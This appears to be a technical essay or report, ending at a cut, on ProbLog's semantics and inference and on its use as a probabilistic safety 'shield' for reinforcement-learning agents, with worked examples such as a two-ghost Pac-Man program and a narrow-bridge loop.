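# ProbLog as a language for safety rules: what its programs mean and what inference costs

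## Logic programs, learning agents and shields

ProbLog is a probabilistic logic programming language. A programmer writes basic statements, a probability for each uncertain one, and rules for drawing conclusions, and ProbLog computes how probable any conclusion is. It was introduced in 2007 as a tool for finding links in biological databases. Since 2023, researchers have also used it to write safety rules for agents, meaning programs or robots that learn by trial and error. Before such an agent acts, a ProbLog program computes the probability that each available action is safe, and the agent becomes less likely to take the risky ones. Training can run to hundreds of thousands of steps, and each step may require a new computation, so the time each computation takes matters a good deal.

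### Facts, rules and queries

Without its probabilities, a ProbLog program is an ordinary logic program, a collection of facts and rules. The following three-line example describes an agent on a grid that can step left or up while a pedestrian stands in the cell to its left.

```
action(left).  action(up).  pedestrian(left).
unsafe(A) :- action(A), pedestrian(A).
safe(A)   :- action(A), \+ unsafe(A).
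```

The first line holds three facts, which are statements that are unconditionally true. The words `left` and `up` are constants, names for particular things. The other two lines are rules. The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so the second line makes a step unsafe if the step is an available action and a pedestrian stands in the cell it leads to. The part before the sign `:-` is the head of the rule and the part after it is the body. The capital `A` is a variable that stands for any constant, so the rule holds for all of them. The sign `\+` means "not".

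A user runs the program by posing a query, such as `safe(up)`. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (De Raedt and Kimmig, 2013) describes two ways of answering one. Forward reasoning starts from the facts and applies the rules until they produce nothing new. Here, `action(left)` and `pedestrian(left)` yield `unsafe(left)`. Backward reasoning starts from the query, finds a rule whose head matches it, and tries to prove each item in the body. For `safe(up)`, the matching rule is the program's third line. One item in its body, `action(up)`, is a fact. The other requires that `unsafe(up)` fail, so the system tries to prove `unsafe(up)`. That proof needs `pedestrian(up)`, which no fact or rule supplies, so it fails and the answer to the query is yes. A user can also put a variable in the query, as in `safe(A)`, to find which actions are safe. The only answer here is `up`.

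This treatment of "not" is called negation as failure. Kimmig (2010), in *A Probabilistic Prolog and its Applications*, defines the negation of a statement as true exactly when the program cannot prove the statement. This is a strong convention for a safety rule. The program treats the upper cell as empty only because it has no fact that puts a pedestrian there. If the programmer forgets a hazard, the program treats a step into that hazard as safe.

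Negation can also leave a program without a definite meaning. If one rule makes `p` true when `q` fails and another makes `q` true when `p` fails, either statement could be the true one. Kimmig describes a simple condition that excludes such circles. Each predicate (the name of a property or relation, like `unsafe`) must be given a rank so that every negated predicate in a rule's body ranks lower than the predicate in its head, and every unnegated one ranks no higher than the head. The grid program meets this condition if `safe` ranks one above everything else, so every statement in the program is either true or false once the facts are fixed.

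Variables keep programs short, but most methods of computing probabilities need rules without them. Grounding is the step that replaces the variables by all relevant constants. In the grid program, each rule has one variable and there are two constants, so grounding produces four rules, among them this one:

```
unsafe(left) :- action(left), pedestrian(left).
```

The number of candidates grows quickly when a rule has several variables, and the word "relevant" then does real work. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, give a complete ProbLog safety program for an agent that moves through a simulated city. It has five actions (the four directions and `stop`), sensors for the four neighbouring cells, and this rule:

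```
unsafe_next :- action(A), transition(A,NextPos), other_agent(NextPos).
```

Two variables and five constants make 25 combinations. Only four match the program's `transition` facts, which list the cell that each move leads to, so a sensible grounding procedure keeps those four.

ProbLog adds little notation to logic programming. Writing `0.8::pedestrian(left)` instead of `pedestrian(left)` makes the fact true with probability 0.8, and the answer to a query is then a probability instead of yes or no.

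### Agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

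The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A car's policy in front of a possible obstacle might be to accelerate with probability 0.5, steer right with probability 0.2, and brake, steer left or do nothing with probability 0.1 each. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards r<sub>t</sub>, each multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where t counts the steps. In the city of Ascari and colleagues, the state is the agent's coordinates and whether it is school time, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise. On the smaller of their two maps γ is 0.99, so reaching the goal at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the return. Reaching it sooner adds more, but during school hours the shortest route runs through pedestrians.

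Nothing in this scheme keeps the agent from dangerous actions, and it has to try actions to learn what they do. A designer can subtract reward for accidents, but the agent learns from the penalty only after an accident has happened. A policy that earns a high reward may still be dangerous. In an experiment from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), set on a slippery cliff beside lava, an agent without protection reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

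### What a shield does

A shield is a component that blocks an agent's unsafe actions, or makes them less likely, while the agent learns or acts. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish post-shields from pre-shields. A post-shield sits between the agent and the environment, checks the action the agent has picked and replaces it if it is unsafe. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The cliff experiment used a pre-shield, which marked each action as safe or unsafe at every step.

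Their running example is a delivery drone on a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. Wind may push the drone sideways. To build a shield with an absolute guarantee, the designer treats the wind as an opponent and computes backwards from the collisions. A cell is dangerous if, whatever the drone does there, the wind can force it into a building or into another dangerous cell. The computation adds such cells until it finds no more. The shield then permits only actions that keep the drone out of them. The guarantee depends on the model being accurate, so the shield offers no protection against a building the model omits.

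Worst-case reasoning of this kind can be too restrictive. Sensors and motors occasionally fail. A model that ignores these failures underestimates the risk, but one that assumes them at every moment may leave the agent with no safe action. The effects of actions are also uncertain, since a gust of wind is possible at any time but usually does not come. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also compute the probability of an accident within a fixed number of steps, and forbid an action if that probability exceeds a threshold even with the safest possible behaviour afterwards. In their demonstration, the wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5%, the shield computed the risk over 20 steps, and the threshold was 0, 3 or 5%. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. But the drones that were allowed a small risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the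 one with a threshold of zero, which flew the long way round the buildings.

A shield of this type computes with probabilities but still either allows or forbids each action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that instead changes how likely the agent is to take each action. In its example, a car's camera reports an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and the safety rules put the chance of a crash at 0.9 if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. A shield with a 5% threshold would forbid it. The probabilistic shield weights each action's probability by its safety, which makes accelerating less likely and actions that are safer than average more likely. The calculation uses the camera's probability directly, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether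 0.8 counts as an obstacle.

Chatterji and Acar (2024) state in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a probabilistic logic shield makes a policy safer on average, but occasionally lets unsafe actions through and does not guarantee that any single step is safe. Where one collision is unacceptable and a trustworthy model exists, a shield that rejects unsafe actions is better.

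Researchers also disagree about how shields affect learning. Yang and colleagues object that rejecting actions can mislead the learner. In a common set-up, the shield filters the actions but the training algorithm updates the policy as though no filter existed, so it may settle on a poor policy even with perfect safety information. Könighofer and colleagues reply, in effect, that a fixed shield and its environment together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such processes also converges here. Both can be right, because the problem arises when the algorithm's updates ignore the shield. An algorithm avoids this problem if it knows which actions the shield has ruled out and updates the restricted policy.

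Shielding the whole policy does not require ProbLog. *ProSh* (2025) also adjusts the distribution over actions before the agent draws one, but does so with learned estimates of future cost and a safe backup action. Yang and colleagues note that Bayesian networks, a standard graphical model of dependent probabilities, could have replaced their logic program. They chose ProbLog partly because it makes planning problems easy to express, and partly because a learning algorithm can compute how the safety probability changes with each input probability, and so can train a neural network through the shield. The program needs to cover only what affects safety, so a designer can state that driving into pedestrians is unsafe without modeling the rest of the city.

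### From biological networks to safety rules

De Raedt and Kimmig trace the combination of logic programs with probabilities to work by David Poole in 1992 and Taisuke Sato in 1995. Sato explained in general terms how independent random facts, together with ordinary rules, define probabilities for everything that follows from them. Systems built on this idea existed by 2000, but Kimmig found them unsuited to large networks because one required each observation to have only one explanation and another became too slow. Her test case was Biomine, a network of about 1,000,000 genes, proteins and other biological objects with 6,000,000 uncertain links, in which many overlapping paths may connect a gene to a disease. De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen introduced the language for such problems in their 2007 paper *ProbLog*, along with a solver that included an approximation algorithm. Shields were developed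 separately for reactive systems, which respond continuously to their surroundings, and were first used in reinforcement learning in 2018. Yang and colleagues combined shields with probabilistic logic programs in 2023. Chatterji and Acar applied the method to games with several learning agents in 2024, and in November 2026 Ascari and colleagues extended it from single actions to longer manoeuvres such as driving to the next intersection.

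### The claim about scale

In their discussion, Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that current methods for solving probabilistic logic programs "become computationally expensive as the state and action spaces grow", citing only a 2015 article by Fierens and colleagues on inference in such programs. They add that their own method scales only linearly with the number of agents, and they leave the question of how a shield's complexity affects the computational load to later work.

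"State space" is an ambiguous measure for a ProbLog shield, although the claim sounds plausible. The two maps of Ascari and colleagues have 529 and 1,849 cells. The safety program for the larger map adds only four sensors and one rule for a military zone, which the smaller map lacks. The program uses only the neighbouring cells, so a grid a hundred times the size would not change it. An extra sensor or action does lengthen the program, as does looking further ahead. Ascari and colleagues write that planning over several steps sharply increases the computation needed for inference. The question is therefore which kinds of growth make a ProbLog safety program need much more computation, and how fast the computation rises with each.

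## What a ProbLog program means

To judge what a ProbLog answer costs, one has to know what the system computes. A ProbLog program assigns a probability to each possible world, the set of everything that is true once every probabilistic fact has come out true or false. The distribution semantics is the account of how it does so. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, set it out for ProbLog. (This is the article that Chatterji and Acar cite, in its 2015 journal version.)

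### From independent facts to a probability

The definition starts from a ground program, one without variables, and has four steps.

1. Choose a truth value for each probabilistic fact. With n facts there are 2<sup>n</sup> ways to do this, and Fierens and colleagues call each of them a total choice.
2. Multiply the probabilities. A fact with probability p contributes p if it is true and 1 − p if it is false.
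3. Apply the rules. The chosen facts and the rules form an ordinary logic program, which settles whether every other statement is true. The result is a possible world, and it has the probability of the total choice behind it.
4. Add up the probabilities of the worlds in which the query is true. The sum is the query's success probability.

In symbols, the probability of a world w is

P(w) = ∏<sub>true</sub> p<sub>i</sub> × ∏<sub>false</sub> (1 − p<sub>i</sub>),

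where the products run over the probabilistic facts that are true and false in w. The probability of a query q is

P(q) = Σ P(w), over all worlds w in which q is true.

A user may also have evidence e, a statement known to be true or false. The probability of q given e is then

P(q | e) = P(q and e) / P(e).

In the third step, rules have a stricter meaning than in ordinary logic. In ordinary logic, "a if b" is true when neither statement holds, when both hold, or when a holds alone. A logic program that contains only the rule `a :- b` has a single model, in which both are false, because nothing makes b true and so nothing makes a true. The rules with a given head therefore define that head, which is true if at least one of their bodies is true and is otherwise false.

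Fierens and colleagues also require that no statement be both a probabilistic fact and the head of a rule. Without this condition, the number in front of a fact need not be the probability of the statement, since a rule could also make the statement true. Two facts about the same statement cause a similar problem. Cozman and Mauá (2017), in *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs*, give the example of `0.5::r` and `0.6::r`, which together make r true with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A designer who entered two cameras' readings of one obstacle this way, as 0.5 and 0.6, would also get 0.8, because the program would treat them as two separate ways for the obstacle to be there rather than two measurements of the same thing.

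### A program with two ghosts

Yang and colleagues give a small program for an agent in a version of the game Pac-Man. With a rule for safety and two comments added (the text after each `%`), it reads:

```
0.2::act(dn); 0.6::act(left); 0.2::act(right).  % policy
0.8::ghost(left).  0.1::ghost(right).           % sensor facts
crash :- act(left), ghost(left).
crash :- act(right), ghost(right).
safe  :- \+ crash.
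```

The first line is an annotated disjunction, a list of mutually exclusive alternatives with their probabilities. It gives the agent's policy, which is to do nothing (`dn`) with probability 0.2, move left with probability 0.6 and move right with probability 0.2. The second line holds two facts whose probabilities come from the agent's sensors. A crash happens if the agent moves towards a ghost.

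Three actions and two ghosts that may each be present or absent make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 worlds.

| Action | Ghost on left | Ghost on right | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 | safe |
| do nothing | yes | no | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144 | safe |
| do nothing | no | yes | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004 | safe |
| do nothing | no | no | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036 | safe |
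| left | yes | yes | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.048 | crash |
| left | yes | no | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432 | crash |
| left | no | yes | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012 | safe |
| left | no | no | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.108 | safe |
| right | yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 | crash |
| right | yes | no | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144 | safe |
| right | no | yes | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004 | crash |
| right | no | no | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036 | safe |

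The twelve probabilities add up to 1. The safe worlds contribute 0.2 when the agent does nothing, 0.012 + 0.108 = 0.12 when it moves left, and 0.144 + 0.036 = 0.18 when it moves right, so P(safe) = 0.2 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.5.

That number describes the policy as a whole. To compare the actions, the shield takes each action in turn as evidence:

- P(safe | act(dn)) = 0.2 / 0.2 = 1
- P(safe | act(left)) = 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2
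- P(safe | act(right)) = 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9

The policy is only half safe because it favours the one action that usually ends in a crash.

The division fails if the policy gives an action probability 0, because both the numerator and P(e) are then 0. The programmer can avoid this by writing the evidence into the program as a certain fact, a method Fierens and colleagues mention for evidence that depends on nothing else in the program. Replacing the whole first line with `act(left).` gives P(safe) = 0.2 directly, whatever the policy was.

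This trick does not work for evidence about derived statements, which the program reaches through rules. Suppose the agent has crashed and a user wants the probability that there was a ghost on the left. The worlds with a crash have a total probability of 0.5, and those that also have a ghost on the left have a total of 0.048 + 0.432 + 0.016 = 0.496, so the answer is 0.496 / 0.5 = 0.992. The original ProbLog system computed only the success probability of a single query. Its successor ProbLog2, which Fierens and colleagues introduced, accepts evidence on any statement and several queries at once. A shield uses this ability to compute the probability of each action given that the outcome is safe.

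### Alternatives and uncertain rules

An annotated disjunction seems to be an exception to the principle that everything starts from independent facts. Three independent facts with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 could not replace it, because the agent would take no action in 25.6% of cases and two or three actions at once in another 23.2%.

De Raedt and Kimmig show how to get the same effect from independent facts by making the choice in sequence. The program first decides whether to take the first alternative. If not, it decides whether to take the second, and so on. The later probabilities have to be larger than the original ones, because the program reaches those decisions only when it has rejected the earlier alternatives. For the alternative in position i, the new probability is

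p̃<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub> / (1 − p<sub>1</sub> − … − p<sub>i−1</sub>).

For the ghost program this gives 0.2 for doing nothing, 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 for moving left and 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 for moving right. A fact with probability 1 is unnecessary, so two switches are enough:

```
0.2::sw(dn).  0.75::sw(left).
act(dn)    :- sw(dn).
act(left)  :- \+ sw(dn), sw(left).
act(right) :- \+ sw(dn), \+ sw(left).
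```

The agent moves left with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and right with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, as before. There are now four probabilistic facts and 16 total choices. Because the second switch makes no difference when the first is on, the 16 choices produce the same 12 combinations of action and ghosts. Success probabilities do not change, but De Raedt and Kimmig warn that the extra switches matter if a user asks for the most probable world. Each world in which the agent does nothing has split into two less probable ones.

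The probabilities in an annotated disjunction may also add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that none of the alternatives holds. This is useful for describing a single hazard whose position is uncertain. The line `0.8::ghost(left); 0.1::ghost(right).` describes one ghost, which is somewhere else with probability 0.1. Every safety value in the example stays the same, because each move depends on only one side. But a rule about being next to any ghost would hold with probability 0.9, compared with 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 if the two facts were independent.

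Rules can be uncertain too. The crash rule in the car example of Yang and colleagues is one:

```
0.9::crash :- act(accel), obstc(front).
```

This is an annotated disjunction with one alternative and a body. It reduces to an ordinary rule with one extra probabilistic fact, which stands for everything that the rule leaves out:

```
0.9::bad_luck.
crash :- act(accel), obstc(front), bad_luck.
```

If several uncertain rules have the same head, each gets its own extra fact, and the rules act as independent causes. De Raedt and Kimmig illustrate this with Russian roulette with two guns, each of which kills with probability 1/6. Pulling both triggers kills with probability 1 − (5/6)² ≈ 0.31. Adding the two probabilities would give 0.33, which double-counts the case where both guns fire.

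A probabilistic fact has one truth value within a world, however many rules use it. In PRISM, an older probabilistic logic language, each use of a random choice is instead a fresh draw. The difference matters when a safety program covers several time steps. In the earlier discussion of shields, the wind displaces a delivery drone with a probability of 5% at each step. If the programmer writes a single fact `0.05::gust` and uses it in the rules for all 20 steps, the wind blows at every step or at none, and the flight is calm with probability 0.95. If each step has its own fact, as in `0.05::gust(T) :- step(T)`, the probability of a calm flight is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36.

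A rule without a probability makes all its conclusions true in the same world. The two-step Pac-Man shield by Yang and colleagues has such a rule for moving ghosts into neighbouring cells. A ghost that is in one cell now is, at the next step, in that cell and all four neighbours in the same world. Yang and colleagues intend this as an assumption about where ghosts can go. The program therefore computes the probability that the agent ends up in a cell a ghost could have reached, which is higher than the probability of colliding with a ghost that moves in only one direction.

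### How rules create dependence

The probabilistic facts are independent, but the statements derived from them usually are not. De Raedt and Kimmig use a program about a burglar alarm:

```
0.1::burglary.           0.2::earthquake.
0.7::hears_alarm(mary).  0.4::hears_alarm(john).
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).
```

The alarm goes off with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so John calls with probability 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.112. If Mary has called, the alarm must have gone off, and the probability that John calls rises to 0.4. No rule connects John with Mary, but their calls are dependent because both follow from the alarm.

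The same method can express any pattern of dependence among true-or-false variables. Cozman and Mauá describe how to translate a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. Each row of the table becomes a rule with its own probabilistic fact. Their example uses three rules and three extra facts to encode an alarm that goes off with probability 0.9 after both a burglary and an earthquake, 0.8 after a burglary alone and 0.1 after an earthquake alone.

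The independence of the basic facts therefore does not limit what a designer can describe, but the designer has to write down common causes. If fog can blind two sensors at once, the program needs a fact for fog and rules that connect it to both sensors. Without such a link, the two sensor facts are independent by definition, and the computed safety can be wrong.

Rules may also run in a circle. In one of Cozman and Mauá's examples, people smoke because of stress or because a smoker influences them:

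```
0.2::stress(b).
0.3::influences(a,b).  0.3::influences(b,a).
smokes(P) :- stress(P).
smokes(P) :- smokes(Q), influences(Q,P).
```

Here a and b may each smoke because the other does. If b is not stressed, ordinary logic would still permit a world in which both smoke, each because of the other. The distribution semantics excludes this world because a statement is true only if it can be proved from the facts. So b smokes with probability 0.2 and a with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Circular definitions are common in safety programs, such as a rule that a cell is dangerous if it leads to another dangerous cell. They cause no difficulty as long as the circle contains no "not".

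### Negation and circular rules

In the ghost program, P(safe) is 1 − P(crash). This works only if the rules settle in every world whether there is a crash.

One way to guarantee this is to write a stratified program. A program's dependency graph has an arrow from each statement in a rule's body to the rule's head, and the arrow is negative if the statement follows a "not". The program is stratified if no cycle contains a negative arrow. One can then compute the truth values in layers, starting with everything that depends on no negation, then the statements that need those results, and so on. The smoking and ghost programs are both stratified, because the smoking program has a cycle but no negative arrows, and the ghost program has a negative arrow from `crash` to `safe` but no cycle.

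Cozman and Mauá apply this test to the ground program. This is more permissive than ranking predicates, the condition that Kimmig describes. Consider a door that changes its state at every step:

```
open(1) :- \+ open(0).
open(2) :- \+ open(1).
```

The predicates can't be ranked, since `open` would have to rank below itself. But the ground statements form a chain, and the program has one meaning, in which the door is closed at step 0, open at step 1 and closed at step 2. Researchers call such programs locally stratified.

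The simplest kind of program that fails the test is the circle of two rules mentioned earlier, in which each statement holds if the other fails:

```
a :- \+ b.
b :- \+ a.
```

Logicians describe what such a program means in two standard ways, the well-founded model and stable models, and most approaches to probabilistic programs build on one of them.

The well-founded model makes a statement true or false only when the rules force that value. The procedure for computing it starts with every statement undetermined and repeats two operations. The first marks a statement as true if some rule for it has a body that is already true. The second marks a group of statements as false if every rule for them either has a body that is already false or relies on another member of the group. Treating statements as a group covers the case of the two smokers who could only support each other. When neither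 operation changes anything, the remaining statements are "undefined". In the world where the agent moves left towards a ghost, the procedure marks `crash` as true and then `safe` as false, and no statement is undefined. In the loop, neither operation applies because each rule depends on a negated statement whose value is still open, so a and b both remain undefined.

A stable model is a set of statements that, when guessed to be true, passes the following test. We delete every rule that has a "not" in front of a statement in the guess, and drop the remaining negated items from the other rules. The guess is stable if the remaining program proves exactly the statements in the guess. The loop formed by `a :- \+ b` and `b :- \+ a` has two stable models. If we guess that only a is true, the rule for b is deleted and the rule for a becomes a fact, so the program proves only a and the guess is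 stable. By symmetry, the guess that only b is true is also stable. The guess that neither is true fails because both rules become facts and the program proves both statements. The guess that both are true fails because both rules are deleted and the program proves neither. The single rule `p :- \+ p` has no stable model.

If the well-founded model leaves nothing undefined, it is also the only stable model, and the two accounts agree. Fierens and colleagues therefore count a ProbLog program as valid only if every total choice leads to a two-valued well-founded model, in which each statement is true or false. The fourth step of the definition depends on this, because the sum for a query either includes a total choice's probability or leaves it out. If a choice leaves the query undefined, its probability counts toward neither the query nor its negation, and the probabilities of the two no longer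 add up to 1. A single such choice makes a program invalid, however improbable the choice is. Local stratification guarantees that a program has no such choices.

### What a loop would tell a shield

Loops like this can arise in safety rules when two parties react to each other. Suppose a car approaches a narrow bridge. With probability 0.3 another car is coming the other way, and it either enters the bridge or waits. A designer who does not know how the other driver decides might write:

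```
0.5::act(go); 0.5::act(stay).
0.3::car.
enters :- car, \+ waits.
waits  :- car, \+ enters.
crash  :- act(go), enters.
safe   :- \+ crash.
```

Staying is safe in every world. Going is safe if there is no other car, and the probability of that is 0.7. If there is another car, the program has two stable models, one with a crash and one without, and the approaches differ in how they treat the remaining probability of 0.3.

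| Approach | Probability that going is safe |
|---|---|
| ProbLog | no answer, since the program is invalid |
| Three-valued well-founded semantics | safe 0.7, undefined 0.3, unsafe 0 |
| Credal semantics | between 0.7 and 1 |
| Equal shares for the stable models | 0.85 |
| Weighted rules (LP-MLN) | about 0.77, with the weights described below |

The credal semantics, which goes back to work by Thomas Lukasiewicz, accepts every way of dividing a total choice's probability among its stable models. A program then defines a set of distributions, and the answer to a query is a lower and an upper probability. Cozman and Mauá show that both are simple sums. The lower probability of q adds up the total choices in which q is true in all stable models. The upper probability adds up those in which q is true in at least one. With evidence e, the lower probability is

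P<sub>low</sub>(q | e) = P<sub>low</sub>(q and e) / [P<sub>low</sub>(q and e) + P<sub>up</sub>(not q and e)],

and exchanging "low" and "up" gives the upper one. On the bridge, going and being safe has lower probability 0.35, and going and crashing has upper probability 0.15. The lower probability that going is safe is therefore 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7.

P-log, a language by Baral, Gelfond and Rushton, produces a single probability. Where the program gives no reason to prefer one stable model over another, P-log divides the probability evenly between them. The principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that fits the given probabilities and assumes as little else as possible, leads to the same division in the bridge example. The crash gets half of 0.3, which is 0.15, and the remaining probability is 0.85.

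An equal division depends on how finely the program describes the alternatives, which is a known weakness. If the designer distinguished between waiting on the road and waiting on the verge, there would be three stable models instead of two. The probability that going is safe would rise from 0.85 to 0.9, even though nothing about the bridge had changed.

LP-MLN, by Lee and Wang, attaches weights to rules and, as in Markov logic, makes a stable model's probability proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. The designer can use the weights to favour one outcome, but they are not probabilities. Suppose that the fact `car` gets the weight ln(0.3/0.7), which would give it probability 0.3 on its own, and that the other rules are strict. If the agent goes, the stable model without another car has relative weight 1, and each of the two with another car has relative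 weight 3/7. Going is safe with probability (1 + 3/7) / (1 + 6/7) = 10/13. However, the probability of another car rises from 0.3 to 6/13, about 0.46, because two of the three stable models include one. A designer who translated sensor readings into weights this way would distort the readings without noticing.

These differences can change what a shield does. A shield that forbids actions with a risk above 20% would allow the car to go if it used equal shares, which put the risk at 15%. It would forbid going if it used the lower credal probability of safety, which allows for a risk of up to 30%. The credal answer fits this program better, since nothing in the program describes the other driver's habits. But a shield that multiplies each action's probability by its safety needs a single number, so the designer would have to pick a point in the interval, and the lower end is the cautious choice.

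Cozman and Mauá prefer the credal semantics to the three-valued one, partly because the latter cannot reason by cases. Suppose that the bridge program also had these two rules:

```
delay :- enters.
delay :- waits.
```

If there is another car, there is a delay whatever the other driver does. In that case `delay` is true in both stable models, so the credal semantics gives it a lower and upper probability of 0.3. The well-founded model leaves `enters` and `waits` undefined, so `delay` is undefined too. Cozman and Mauá also object that "undefined" covers very different cases, such as a program that contradicts itself and one that simply has several solutions.

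An advantage of the three-valued semantics is that it always gives some answer. The credal semantics requires at least one stable model for every total choice, so a single rule like `p :- \+ p` can leave the whole program without a meaning. The three-valued semantics would leave p undefined and still give answers about everything else. Credal inference is also generally harder in theory.

ProbLog's refusal is less of a handicap than it may appear. Fabrizio Riguzzi, whose position Cozman and Mauá report, argues that uncertainty belongs in the probabilistic choices and not in the treatment of negation. On the bridge, this means replacing the loop by an annotated disjunction:

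```
0.9::enters; 0.1::waits :- car.
```

The program is now valid, and going is safe with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73. Replacing 0.9 with x gives 1 − 0.3x. As x goes from 0 to 1, this probability covers exactly the credal interval, and x = 0.5 gives the equal division. A designer who does not know x can run the program with x = 0 and x = 1 and see whether the difference matters. For a safety rule, this seems the best approach because it makes the assumption about the other driver visible in the program, where someone can question it or replace it with data.

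### Continuous quantities

Everything so far concerns statements that are true or false, but many safety rules are about distances and speeds. Zuidberg Dos Martires, De Raedt and Kimmig (2023), in *Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains*, extend ProbLog to such quantities in a language called DC-ProbLog. A program can define a variable with a continuous distribution and use comparisons in its rules:

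```
gap ~ normal(6,1).
close      :- gap < 5.
very_close :- gap < 4.
```

The first line gives the distance to the next car a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. In any world the distance has a definite value, so each comparison is either true or false, and the rules work as before. `close` has probability 0.159 and `very_close` has probability 0.023.

The comparisons take the place of the probabilistic facts, but they need not be independent. For example, a gap below 4 is always below 5. If a designer replaced the variable with two independent facts that had the same probabilities as the comparisons, about 2% of the total probability would go to impossible worlds where the other car is "very close" but not "close".

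One variable's distribution may depend on the value of another. For example, a shop owner fills bags with sweets, and the number of red sweets in a bag determines the average number of yellow ones. Three conditions ensure that the definitions make sense. Each variable may depend, directly or indirectly, on only finitely many others. No variable may depend on itself. Every value that a variable can take must be valid wherever the program uses it. For instance, a normally distributed variable can be negative, so it cannot serve as the mean of a Poisson distribution, which describes counts.

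Ordinary ProbLog is the special case in which every variable has finitely many values. The fact `0.5::large` becomes a variable that is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a rule that makes `large` true if the variable is 1. For continuous variables, the inference method of Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues draws random values, evaluates the comparisons and averages the results, so its answers are estimates.

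The probabilistic logic shields of Yang and colleagues use only the discrete language, which also restricts the agent's actions. In their car-racing experiment, the original game accepts any amount of steering, gas and braking within fixed limits. They reduced this to five actions, such as turning the wheel fully to the left or braking at 80%, so that the policy would fit into an annotated disjunction.

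## How the probability of a query is computed

The table for the two-ghost program has 12 rows. With 30 independent sensor facts, it would have more than a billion rows for every action, so listing the worlds is too slow for an agent that has to act many times a second. ProbLog2 computes the same probability with the method of Fierens and colleagues, which turns the program into a Boolean formula (variables joined by "and", "or" and "not") and then converts that formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications.

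| Step | Input | Output | What can make the output very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | program, query, evidence | relevant rules without variables | rules with several variables |
| Conversion | ground rules | Boolean formula | circular rules |
| Weighting | formula, probabilities | weighted formula | nothing, since each variable gets two numbers |
| Compilation | formula | circuit | facts that interact in many combinations |
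| Evaluation | circuit, weights | probability | nothing, since the output is one number |

### Finding the relevant rules

ProbLog2 grounds a program by reasoning backward from the query and the evidence, keeping only the ground rules it reaches. A rule with three variables over 100 cells has a million ground versions, and the search may never reach most of them. ProbLog2 also stores every statement it has already tried to prove, which avoids repeated work and stops the search from running forever when rules are circular.

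If a user of the burglar alarm program asks how probable a burglary is given that John has called, ProbLog2 leaves out everything about Mary, because no proof of a burglary or of John's call mentions her. ProbLog2 can also use evidence to remove rules. In a larger version of the smoking program, the evidence might be that a third person does not smoke. The rule by which that person would influence a friend can then never apply, so ProbLog2 leaves it out. It keeps the rules about why the third person might smoke, because their failure makes it less likely, for instance, that the person is stressed.

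In experiments by Fierens and colleagues, leaving out rules that could not apply given the evidence shrank the ground programs by only 17% on average, but it cut the number of clauses in the resulting formulas by up to 90%. Circular rules explain the difference, as described in the next step.

### Turning rules into a formula

The formula has to state explicitly that a head is false when none of its rules applies. For rules without circles, a simple translation called Clark's completion does this. It collects all the rules for a statement and makes the statement equivalent to the "or" of their bodies. With ⇔ for "exactly when", the ghost program becomes:

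```
crash ⇔ (act(left) and ghost(left)) or (act(right) and ghost(right))
safe  ⇔ not crash
exactly one of act(dn), act(left), act(right) is true
```

The last line expresses the annotated disjunction. Each assignment of truth values that satisfies the formula corresponds to one row of the table of worlds.

Many compilers require the formula as a list of clauses. A clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables, and all the clauses must hold. Careless rewriting can produce a very large number of clauses. If there were ten directions, each with its own ghost, multiplying out the line for `crash` would give 1,034 clauses. The usual remedy is to add a helper variable for each rule body, such as `hit(left)` for "the agent moves left and there is a ghost on the left". With ten helpers, 41 clauses are enough.

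### Breaking circles

Completion fails when a statement depends on itself, directly or through other rules. The rules `p :- q` and `q :- p` both turn into p ⇔ q, which holds when p and q are both true or both false. The program allows only the second solution, because nothing makes p or q true to begin with. *Canonical Logic Programs are Succinctly Incomparable with Propositional Formulas* (2014) gives a smaller example, the single rule "x if x". Its completion lets x be true or false, while the program makes x false.

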